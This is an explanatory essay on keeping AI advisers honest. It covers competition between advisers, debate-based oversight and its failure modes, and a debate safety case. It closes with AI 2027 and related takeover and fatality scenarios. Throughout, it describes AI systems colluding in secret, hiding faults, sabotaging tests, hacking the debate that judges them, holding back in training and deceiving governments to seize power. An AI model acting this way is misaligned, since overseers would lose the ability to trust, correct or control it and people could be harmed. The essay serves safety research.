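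For this to match what the user wants, the biases in the second bracket must cancel, or at least add up to a constant. The total in the first bracket must be positive, but it does not have to equal 1. Collina and colleagues point out that the weights can add up to any amount, so a small total can be scaled up. An adviser's α may therefore be zero or even negative if others make up for it, but at least one adviser must have a positive α. According to Collina and colleagues, Ronen Gradwohl and others had earlier also found that competition could make advisers fully honest, but they assumed that each adviser had some chance of being perfectly aligned.

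An example with paperclips and staples shows what happens when every α is zero. Suppose the city's engineers have a stock of steel. If the water main is corroded, they should use the steel to repair it. If not, they should sell it to a factory that will make half of it into paperclips and half into staples. The main is corroded 30 per cent of the time, and only the advisers can tell when. The right decision is worth 1 to the engineers and the wrong one 0. One adviser wants only paperclips and the other only staples, so each values a sale at 1 and a repair at 0.

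If both advisers keep quiet, the engineers sell every time, since selling is right 70 per cent of the time. The engineers then get 0.7 on average and each adviser gets 1. If either adviser told the truth, the engineers would get 1 and both advisers would get 0.7, so neither speaks up, even though they have made no side deal and exchanged no messages. Their aims differ, but a sale scores higher under both, and under every weighted sum of them.

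Now suppose each adviser values the right decision as much as the engineers do, but also gets an extra 2 from every sale. Silence is worth 0.7 + 2 = 2.7 to each adviser, and honesty is worth 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.4, so they still keep quiet even though each is partly aligned. Adding a hundred advisers with the same bias would make no difference, because averaging identical biases leaves the bias unchanged. The advisers would tell the truth only if a sale were worth less than 1 to them, which is less than the right decision is worth to them.

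Suppose one of the caring advisers is replaced by a system that cares nothing for people and loses 2 from every sale, perhaps because a competing factory built it. This adviser loses 2 if it stays silent and 1.4 if it is honest, so it tells the engineers about the corrosion. It would prefer to exaggerate so that they repair sound pipes too, but then the caring adviser would gain by correcting it. The two biases cancel and leave only the caring adviser's interest in the right decision. So having *each* adviser partly aligned is neither necessary nor sufficient for good advice.

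However, a little care is not always enough, even when the biases nearly cancel. Let m be the advisers' weighted average care, and r the largest amount of bias left over after cancelling. Scaling up the care to match the user's preferences also scales up the leftover bias, so ε becomes r ÷ m and the user may lose up to 2r ÷ m. With r = 0.01, she can lose at most 0.04 if average care is 0.5, but up to 0.4 if it is 0.05. If average care is 0.01, the bound is 2, which guarantees nothing because her values only run from 0 to 1.

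The theorem concerns what advisers want the user to do, whatever their reasons. One adviser might want only clean water and another only cheap water, without either caring about the people who drink it. Even an indifferent adviser has a positive α if the city pays it every time its advice turns out to be right, for as long as it values the payments. People can therefore use their leverage over advisers to meet the theorem's condition when the advisers don't care about them. Hume applied a similar test to divided government, asking whether each body's separate interest agreed with the public's.

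Market alignment is sufficient for good advice but not always necessary. Suppose the engineers must choose among three plans for the steel and cannot tell which one mends the main, which makes only paperclips and which makes only staples. They will hire one adviser. If the paperclip adviser loses the job, the steel may all go to staples, so it would rather be slightly more honest than its rival and keep a smaller chance of getting the steel. The staples adviser reasons the same way, and in the only equilibrium the engineers learn which plan mends the main. The theorem does not guarantee this result. The two systems care about nobody, but they keep each other honest because none of the three plans benefits both. The factory that makes both products removes that conflict.

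### Testing whether biases cancel

Collina and colleagues tested how often real preferences meet the condition. They asked the language model GPT-4.1 mini to judge 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset as an ordinary person would, and treated its scores as the user's preferences. They created 100 advisers by giving the same model 100 rewordings of the instruction. For a second test, they used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. They treated each film's average human rating as the user's preference and used 100 advisers prompted to act as versions of a typical viewer.

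The researchers chose the weights on one part of the data and measured the error on the rest. With all 100 advisers, the best weighted combination had an average squared error about 52 per cent lower than the best single adviser on ETHICS. On MovieLens, the reduction was 71 per cent when the weights had to add up to 1 and 75 per cent when they did not. Without that requirement, only about 18 advisers on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens had any weight.

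Simple averaging did badly, and on MovieLens it did worse than the best single adviser. This suggests that the advisers shared a bias rather than erring randomly in different directions. Advisers with more varied instructions, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films, gave similar overall results.

Another test used American opinion polls and the answers that nine language models gave to the same questions. The researchers sampled 50 people from each of several surveys and tried to reproduce each person's answers using the models' answers. A weighted combination consistently came closer than any single model, and the error generally fell as they added models.

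These results support the idea that a group of advisers can contain a better match than any one of them. They are weaker evidence about ε, the largest gap for any action in any state, because an average can hide a large gap. If 999 scenarios matched perfectly and one was off by 0.5, the average squared error would be only 0.00025, but ε could be as high as 0.5. Collina and colleagues note that the condition only has to hold for outcomes that could occur in equilibrium or under aligned advice, which helps if the bad case is not among them. In most of these tests, the advisers were also one model prompted to play different parts, and a system that hides its goals may have a bias quite unlike the difference between two wordings of a prompt.

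The researchers also simulated the game itself, using small tables of values for five or six advisers. They calculated the worst equilibrium for the user, and they let the advisers take turns revising their offers until none could do better by changing. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and in all but a few cases she did better. Adding a second adviser often helped her a great deal. Because the simulated advisers were calculations that always found their best move, the simulations test the mathematics but don't show how language models would play.

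### Whether different models make different mistakes

Collina and colleagues suggest that if every developer aims at the user's preferences and misses at random, the errors will average out over enough models. Their formula requires about 610 independently trained advisers to be 99 per cent sure that ε is no more than 0.1, assuming ten possible actions, 100 possible states and equal weights. But only a few companies train the most capable models, and they use similar methods and much of the same text. If this makes all the models err in the same direction, even 610 would be too few.

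Researchers have mostly studied whether models make the same errors, not whether they have similar aims. An adviser in the theorem knows the truth and may hide it, whereas a model that makes an error has often failed to find the truth. Shared errors still matter, because competition cannot reveal the corroded main if every adviser has overlooked it. They also suggest that companies are producing similar models, whose aims may well be similar too.

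*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 130 models to difficult multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will agree most of the time because both are right, so the paper measured how much more they agree than they would if their errors were independent. For example, if two models are each right on 90 per cent of questions with two options, and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent. If they instead agree on 91 per cent, they score (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every answer.

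More capable models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. In a separate test, nine models judged the answers of 39 others, and each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. This remained true after the researchers controlled for differences in the models' accuracy. They could not determine what causes the similarity, and multiple-choice questions are a narrow test.

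*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accuracy also mattered, and accurate models from different companies shared many errors.

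Recent models also tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90 per cent of the time on one dataset, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ provides about as much evidence as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. For these three, that is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

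Six leading models provided as much evidence as 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.8. The larger group was still slightly less accurate by majority vote than the three strongest judges. Karnofsky proposed including some systems with deliberately limited abilities to make coordination harder, and the gain in independent evidence is another reason to do so. However, small models do not always differ from one another. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between the numerical estimates of different small models, so that 30 estimates were worth fewer than two independent ones.

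How much models differ depends heavily on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini alone. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used 62 quite different tasks, found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while eight other models had an average correlation of about 0.90 with one another. A city that wanted independent advisers would have to test them on its own kind of problem.

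A majority vote may miss the right answer even when one adviser has it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. When models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer. Collina and colleagues do not rely on voting, because their user can recognise which adviser serves her best. That ability matters a good deal if the adviser who is right is usually outnumbered.

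There is less evidence about shared preferences, which bear more directly on the theorem. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that models' preferences became more alike as the models grew larger, and suggested overlapping training text as the cause. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that leading models cluster near one extreme of the human range, where people give the answers society most approves of. No cancelling is needed if models are converging on what their users want, but a shared bias toward anything else will survive in every weighted average.

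### What the user must still be able to do

In a Nash equilibrium, no adviser can gain by changing its advice alone, but several could still gain by changing their advice together, as in a side deal. Such a deal is harder to make when the biases cancel exactly, because anything that hurts the user lowers the advisers' weighted total payoff, so at least one of them loses. In the drug example, adviser A gains 0.2 if B stays silent, but B loses 0.4, so A cannot gain enough to compensate B.

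When the weights are unequal, payments between the advisers can make a lie benefit both of them. Suppose the first adviser has a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and a lie lowers the first's payoff by 0.1 and raises the second's by 0.4. The user loses 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.05. If the second adviser pays the first 0.2, both advisers gain. The advisers might also make a deal about something other than advice, such as overpowering the user and dividing what she owns. This is impossible in the game, where they can affect the world only through her decisions.

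The user also has to judge the advisers. In the version where she hires one, she must know how well each would serve her across all the cases she will face. The engineers could learn this about advice on pipes, because a neglected main eventually bursts. It would be harder to learn about a plan whose effects appear only after twenty years, or about advice that would be disastrous to follow even once.

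Her test is useful only if the advisers keep behaving as they did during it. Collina and colleagues think this assumption suits models with fixed parameters that keep little information between conversations. They expect AI agents with lasting memories to require a different theory, in which advisers do not commit in advance. An agent that could tell when the engineers were testing it might give honest advice only until they signed the contract.

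Four of the same researchers have since extended the theorem to many users who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that each user can still do well if every company can tailor its model to each person. If a company has to offer everyone the same model, it may withhold information from all users to stop some from acting in a way it dislikes, and in some equilibria nobody learns anything useful. The new version also allows advisers to know different things, but it guarantees only what a user could get from information that all the advisers share, so it does not cover the corroded main if only the planner knows about it.

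All of these results concern the quality of advice, assuming that people make the final decision. The advisers' biases are least likely to cancel when that decision is about the AI systems themselves. Suppose the council asks the planner and the auditor whether it can safely give up its power to shut them down. Both would benefit if it did, given almost any long-term aims, just as the paperclip and staples advisers both benefited from a sale. The council would need an adviser that stands to lose when other AI systems gain power, or one that cares more about the residents than about its own gain.

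## Debate between AI systems trained to win

The advisers in Collina and colleagues' theorem have whatever biases their makers left in them, and the user depends on those biases cancelling out. Developers could instead create the opposition by training two AI systems so that one wins only if the other loses. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The two systems receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge, who may know much less than either system, decides which one gave the most true, useful information. One model can play both sides, as in programs that learn Go by playing themselves, so that neither side is much stronger.

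Irving and colleagues give the example of a person who asks two AI systems where to go on holiday and judges their debate. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. She leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first system points out that her passport will not arrive in time. Its opponent replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can say nothing more to change her mind. She has seen a single line of objections rather than a full list of arguments, but each objection came from a system that would lose if it missed a better one. If there were a stronger objection to Bali, the system that chose Alaska should have raised it, so its silence is evidence that Bali is a good answer.

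When the AI auditor in the city's water department doesn't report a corroded main, the engineers can infer very little from its silence, because it may have a reason to hide the fault. Debate is supposed to remove that reason.

The honest system should win if, as Irving and colleagues claim, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose the planner says that the city spent $6 million on 1,024 pipe repairs, and the auditor disputes the total. The planner must split the total between the two halves of the list, and the auditor picks the half whose figure it thinks is wrong. They then repeat the process with that half. If a total is false, the figure for at least one of its halves must also be false. After ten steps only one repair is left, and an engineer can check the invoice. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

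They also proved a general result about judges limited to polynomial-time calculations, whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. With one adviser, such a judge can settle any question whose answer has a proof she can check. With two perfect debaters, she can settle any question that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) showed that she needs to read only about 23 bits of a debate to check anything that a circuit of a million logic gates can compute.

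Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy because no real system plays perfectly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that even a superhuman system is unlikely to solve the hardest problems of this kind and concludes that research should focus on what debaters can learn.

In a small first experiment, two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing six of its pixels to a judge. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge identified 59.4 per cent of digits from six random pixels, but 88.9 per cent from the pixels the debaters chose. Accuracy was only 74.4 per cent when the program arguing for a false digit did not have to name it in advance, because it could switch to a different false digit during the game.

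### Flaws that neither side can find

Dividing the list of repairs exposes a lie only if the auditor can tell which half contains it. In an obfuscated argument, both sides know that there is a flaw but neither can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with very large numbers. A quick test can show that a number is not prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors if it is the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater can claim that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and say that none of them contains a factor. Its opponent knows this is false but has to guess which range to challenge. The dishonest debater then divides that range into ten. After six rounds, the chance that the opponent has guessed right every time is one in a million.

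When Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had people debate tricky physics questions, they found that debaters with the wrong answer could build long chains of argument that their opponents could not rebut simply, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates that an honest side can always win with a realistic amount of computing. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument, which in a debate about a computer program would mean explaining how every piece of the code works.

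Prover-estimator debate is meant to avoid this. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to give a probability for each. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. It gains if it is right and loses if it is wrong, in proportion to how far off the probability was. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until a person can check what is left.

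In the example of the ten ranges, the estimator can say that each has a 10 per cent chance of containing a factor. If the prover picks a range at random and says that 10 per cent is too high, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so on average it gains nothing. A prover who knows that the number is prime can say the same about any range and gain 0.1 every time. The estimator can therefore defeat an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw.

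However, an estimator can use the same method against a true argument. A 10 per cent doubt about each of ten ranges is enough to make the whole claim look false. If a thousand subclaims must all be true, a 0.1 per cent doubt about each would be enough, and an honest prover would gain almost nothing by exposing such small exaggerations. Other arguments are harder to discredit this way. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the estimator would have to cast a 25 per cent doubt on each favourable study to overturn the majority.

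Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 for the drug studies and 10 for the ten ranges. They prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debaters break the argument down. For d = 5, that is 1/4,096 if ρ is 4 and 1/1,000,000 if ρ is 10. Delicate arguments therefore provide very little reward to train on, and the judge will tend to reject them even when they are true, which makes the method less useful but not less safe.

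An early version of the proof had an error in the main theorem, which three later co-authors found and fixed. The corrected theorem still lets the estimator use a great deal of computation. The limit on that computation is about 84 million times larger if each claim has ten subclaims instead of two.

### How well judges do

The theory assumes a judge who can settle the last small point correctly. Early experiments tested this by letting debaters read a story that the judge could not see. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that debates of one or two turns had not significantly helped judges, but human judges did better in longer debates where they could ask questions. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that human and AI judges became more accurate as the AI debaters grew stronger.

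Much of the benefit may come from quotations from a hidden story, which give the judge evidence she would otherwise lack. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debaters without such an advantage and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that both teams found judges did better with two debaters than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

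In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 human judges on little-known scientific and technical developments. The judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic. They also ran similar tests with AI judges.

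| Judges | What they saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped people, while a single adviser did not. Individual human judges were still wrong about four times in ten, compared with five in ten for guessing. The AI judges' results were mixed, and the small fall for Claude Sonnet 4 may have been chance. The AI results matter because developers need far more verdicts than people have time to give, so AI judges would have to decide most debates in training.

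Debaters can also win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side used extra length, jargon, fallacies or an early framing meant to stick in the judge's mind, while the facts of the story stayed the same. These techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers used only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But a system trained to win would also keep whatever worked on judges.

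*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but the success rate in all four games fell as the system grew stronger and the gap widened.

### What happens when systems train to win

Most of these experiments told a model which side to argue. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind instead trained a model through debate. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style mathematics problems. In the debates, the same model also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's 0.25.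 The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a failure known as reward hacking. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with a critic and 72.6 per cent without one. A model rewarded directly for correct answers peaked at 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with a critic, which is probably the more useful result because developers who do not know the right answers cannot tell when to stop training.

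In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge by default.

In another experiment, the model was prompted to be misaligned. Training still raised its accuracy, and training with debate raised it more than training without a critic. This is encouraging because it suggests that a reward for winning can override an unwanted aim. But an aim that comes from a prompt may be much easier to override than one acquired in training, and the model had nothing to gain outside the debate from answering a mathematics problem incorrectly.

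### What the debaters must want

A debater does not have to care about people, but it must want to win more than it wants anything it could gain if people lost control. Developers can make the rewards for a debate constant-sum, but they cannot do the same for everything else the two systems might want.

Suppose the planner proposes new control software for the pumps, with a hidden weakness that would raise both systems' chance of escaping human control by one in a million. The auditor is certain to win if it points out the weakness and has an even chance if it doesn't. By staying silent it gives up half a win on average, so it will do so only if escape is worth more to it than 0.5 ÷ 0.000001 = 500,000 wins. A system whose only goal is to win the debate will always point out the weakness, but one with a vast goal that it could achieve only by escaping may not.

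Irving and colleagues imagined one debater hacking the computer that runs the debate so that both sides "win forever". Its opponent could win the current debate by reporting the attempt, but would do so only if it preferred that one win to winning forever. They also rejected the idea of rewarding both debaters for honesty, because nobody can define honesty well enough to score it and the two could agree on the same lie.

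*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes replacing competitive debate with a form of mediation in which following the truth is supposed to be the quickest way to agree. This might suit systems that honestly disagree, but systems with a shared interest in a falsehood could probably agree on it even faster.

Training to win may not correct a debater that passes up wins because of its other goals, since training can reinforce only the moves a system tries. If both debaters avoid a certain kind of objection, neither wins with it, and the gap doesn't show up in their results. Using one model for both sides keeps the debaters equally strong, but it also gives each an opponent with the same reasons to hold back. Researchers call holding back in this way exploration hacking. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exploration Hacking* that models deliberately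 trained to hold back can resist later training in some tasks.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, outlines the argument a company would need to make before using a somewhat superhuman AI system for its own research. Such a system might sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results. The company would have to show that training had taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible, and that playing well requires mostly correct answers. It would also have to keep training the system during use so that its error rate did not rise, and show that the remaining errors could not cause a disaster.

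Buhl and colleagues treat every remaining error as if the system had chosen it to do the most harm, rather than assuming that the system means well. Suppose the system takes 2,000 actions in each session and 0.5 per cent of them, or about 10, are bad. If sabotage takes 50 bad actions, a single session is probably safe. But five sessions together would have enough, so this works only if sessions cannot build on one another. The company would therefore run the system in a data centre with no outside connection and reset it after each session. Even then, copies of the same system might coordinate without exchanging messages. The system is also meant to be used only where a few mistakes do little damage, which would exclude many of the most dangerous uses.

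The argument requires evidence that the debaters are not holding back, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get it reliably. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the opponent soon wins much more often, there were good moves that neither side had been using. This test might reveal little if the opponent is also holding back. An AI model trained to imitate human judges would decide most debates, and it might collude with the debaters by deliberately mispredicting what people would say. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

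*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes the wider approach, saying that safety cases for AI alignment rarely consider hazards over a system's whole life, whereas engineers in other safety-critical industries do.

### Aligned with the game or with people

An AI system trained to win debates is aligned with winning, which is different from being aligned with people. If the judge favours long answers, it will write long answers. It will point out a corroded main if that helps it win, but it has no reason to mention the problem outside a debate. Buhl and colleagues list getting from honest answers to well-intentioned actions as one of the problems still to be solved.

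A system that wants to win can check its rival without caring about people, at least while people or a judge they can trust decide who wins. Whether wanting to win is also a form of partial alignment depends on what the system counts as winning. If it wants the judge's genuine verdict on the current debate, it gives some weight to human authority, because a verdict it got by hacking would be worthless to it. If it only wants the reward, or as many wins as possible, it is an indifferent system that works in exchange for what people give it, and it would do better to take control of the judge.

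Debate requires systems that aim for a genuine verdict. Developers would have to instil that aim, and a long record of wins would not confirm that they had succeeded.

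## Rivals that care a little about people

A system trained to win debates could report a corroded water main without caring about the people who drink the water, as long as people judge the debates. Care matters more once people have little leverage left. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes that situation in a month-by-month story with two endings. In both, an American AI system and a Chinese one make a secret deal, but nearly everyone dies in one ending, and people survive and grow rich in the other. The story is a forecast, so it isn't evidence of how real systems would behave. But it gives the terms of both deals, which differ mainly in whether one of the two systems cares about people.

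### The two deals in *AI 2027*

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has a model called Agent-4 that is secretly misaligned. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and Agent-4 shapes its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Those goals are muddled, but are roughly to do impressive research and gather knowledge, resources and power. In 2028 a Chinese system, DeepCent-2, recognises that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do if it had the chance. The two want somewhat different things, but they agree to support each other's interests against people. Each AI then persuades its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries let AI systems direct new factories and armed forces.

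In 2029 the systems propose a peace deal in which both countries stop the arms build-up and replace their AI systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. Its goal is supposed to be everyone's flourishing, but it inherits the goals of the two misaligned systems, much like the successor that Ruthenis expected AI systems to build. International monitors watch the changeover, but they can check only which program the chips are running, not whether its goals are safe. Consensus-1 waits until robots and factories have filled most of the other available land. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

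In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain's oversight committee votes six to four to stop and reassess. Researchers cut the channel through which half a million copies of Agent-4 had been sharing their thoughts, then question copies separately. The copies all claim that their research is too complicated for people to understand, but they contradict one another when the researchers ask for details. The company shuts Agent-4 down and trains a new line of models, starting with ones whose reasoning people can read. By April 2028 this work has produced Safer-4, a superintelligence that shares its American overseers' aims.

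Safer-4 suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats pass the warning on to Chinese leaders, who suspect a trick. The leaders run some tests that Safer-4 designed, and DeepCent-2 passes, possibly because it has sabotaged them. Safer-4's warning is correct, but the leaders take no further action because they don't trust its source.

In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4. It admits, in a way it could later deny, that it doesn't care about China and wants to spend the rest of time gathering power, computing capacity and certain kinds of information. It asks what Safer-4 will offer.

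| | Race ending, 2029 | Slowdown ending, July 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| American system | Misaligned | Aligned with its American overseers |
| Chinese system | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Public terms | End the arms build-up and install a successor that wants both countries to flourish | A peace treaty that gives both countries nearly everything they want |
| Real terms | The successor pursues the goals of both AI systems | Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and a free hand on Earth, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest |
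| Enforcement | Consensus-1 replaces both systems | Consensus-1 puts the treaty above any later order or retraining, on chips that can run nothing else |
| Who knows the real terms | Only the AI systems | The AI systems and the White House |

DeepCent-2 also agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more of the resources. In 2030 protests break out in China, its AI systems sabotage the government's response, and there is a bloodless coup, followed by elections.

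In both endings, people install a jointly designed successor that they cannot inspect. The outcomes differ because Safer-4 cared about people and wanted them and Earth left alone. DeepCent-2 lost little by agreeing to this, because almost everything it wanted was somewhere else. If the story is right, one caring system can be enough to protect people, even when its rival is thoroughly misaligned. However, Safer-4 was also on the stronger side, it had a way to make the deal binding, and its rival had no particular use for Earth.

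Safer-4's care is also partial. It tells DeepCent-2 that it hopes to fill the universe with worlds for Americans and their allies. It is also unclear whether people in general keep authority, because an afterword to *AI 2027* leaves open whether the small committee that controls Safer-4 ever gives up its power. The afterword also calls the ending's assumptions about alignment optimistic and says the ending is not a plan to aim for. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the story, now backs a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade.

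### What it costs to spare people

DeepCent-2 gave Earth away because Earth is a tiny part of what a superintelligence could use. Some researchers think a very small amount of care would therefore be enough to save people. Nate Soares and Paul Christiano argued about this in the comments on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023).

Soares's post concerns an AI system that is completely indifferent to people. He thinks it would kill them because living things contain energy it can use, because enclosing the sun to collect sunlight would freeze the Earth, and because people who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a rival. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. The remaining horses are alive because some people like having them around, and he accepts that an AI system that liked having people around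 would spare them too. But he thinks getting a system to care even a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

Christiano replied that Soares should quantify the argument. He guessed that a system would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. He thought most of the loss from sparing people would come from delay, since keeping the Earth habitable would set back the system's expansion by something like a month. Even a very slight wish for people to live, or to die, would then outweigh that gain. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment or respecting gods they doubt exist. Christiano did not see how anyone could be confident that an AI system would care less about people than that.

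In a comment on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), he still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. He thought the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover was conflict between powerful AI systems, because a system at war may lose everything by waiting a few days, while a single ruler loses almost nothing by waiting a month.

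An AI system gives up far more to keep the Earth habitable if it has a rival. Suppose two systems control equal shares of a robot economy that doubles every year, roughly the rate Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine, and each will eventually own a part of the universe in proportion to its size. If one stops growing for a month to keep the Earth habitable, it will be 2^(−1/12), or about 94 per cent, as large as its rival, and its share will fall from 50 to 48.6 per cent. That loss of 1.4 per cent of the universe is 14 million times the billionth that a single ruler would give up. If the economy doubled every month, the same pause would reduce the system's share to a third.

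A system that would give up a millionth of the universe to save people would therefore spare them if it ruled alone, but might let them die if it had a rival. If both systems cared that much and agreed to stop for the same month, neither would fall behind, and each would again give up very little. So a side deal between these systems could save people, whereas one between indifferent systems would probably doom them.

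Soares did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought one system could fairly easily gain a decisive advantage. If so, that system would soon rule alone, and sparing people would take few of its resources.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt asks how many people would die if misaligned AI systems took over. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He gives about an 85 per cent chance that the systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else would reward them for it. He puts the chance that a small motive would not be enough at about 20 per cent, so the chance that the motive exists and is enough is roughly 70 per cent (0.85 × 0.8).

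A small motive might fail because the systems are impatient or never get round to something that matters so little to them. It might also fail if several systems are in an industrial race and cannot agree to slow down, as in the example of the month's delay. It would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover itself, when killing people might help a system win. Overall, Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. He adds that people would have lost control of the future in any case.

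### Caring and paying

In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a reader objected that a system that cares slightly about people may still spend none of its resources on them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than one apple in every hundred purchases. A billionth of the reachable universe might be an entire galaxy, and a system could care about the Earth but always prefer one more galaxy.

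Greenblatt answered that by slight care he means being willing to make that sacrifice. He pointed out that even people who try to do the most good overall would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, because they care about how they treat others as well as the final result. The reader doubted that training by reward would produce this attitude. They did not settle the point, and *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) also describes the wider dispute as unresolved.

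Another form of care would avoid the comparison with galaxies. A commenter under Soares's first post suggested that AI systems might learn from human culture to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist. Such a system would not create people if there were none, but it would respect the boundaries of those it found. AI systems seem more likely to pick up this respect from human writing than a passion for human welfare. But a system that only respects people's boundaries has no reason to stop another system from violating them.

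### A coalition around people

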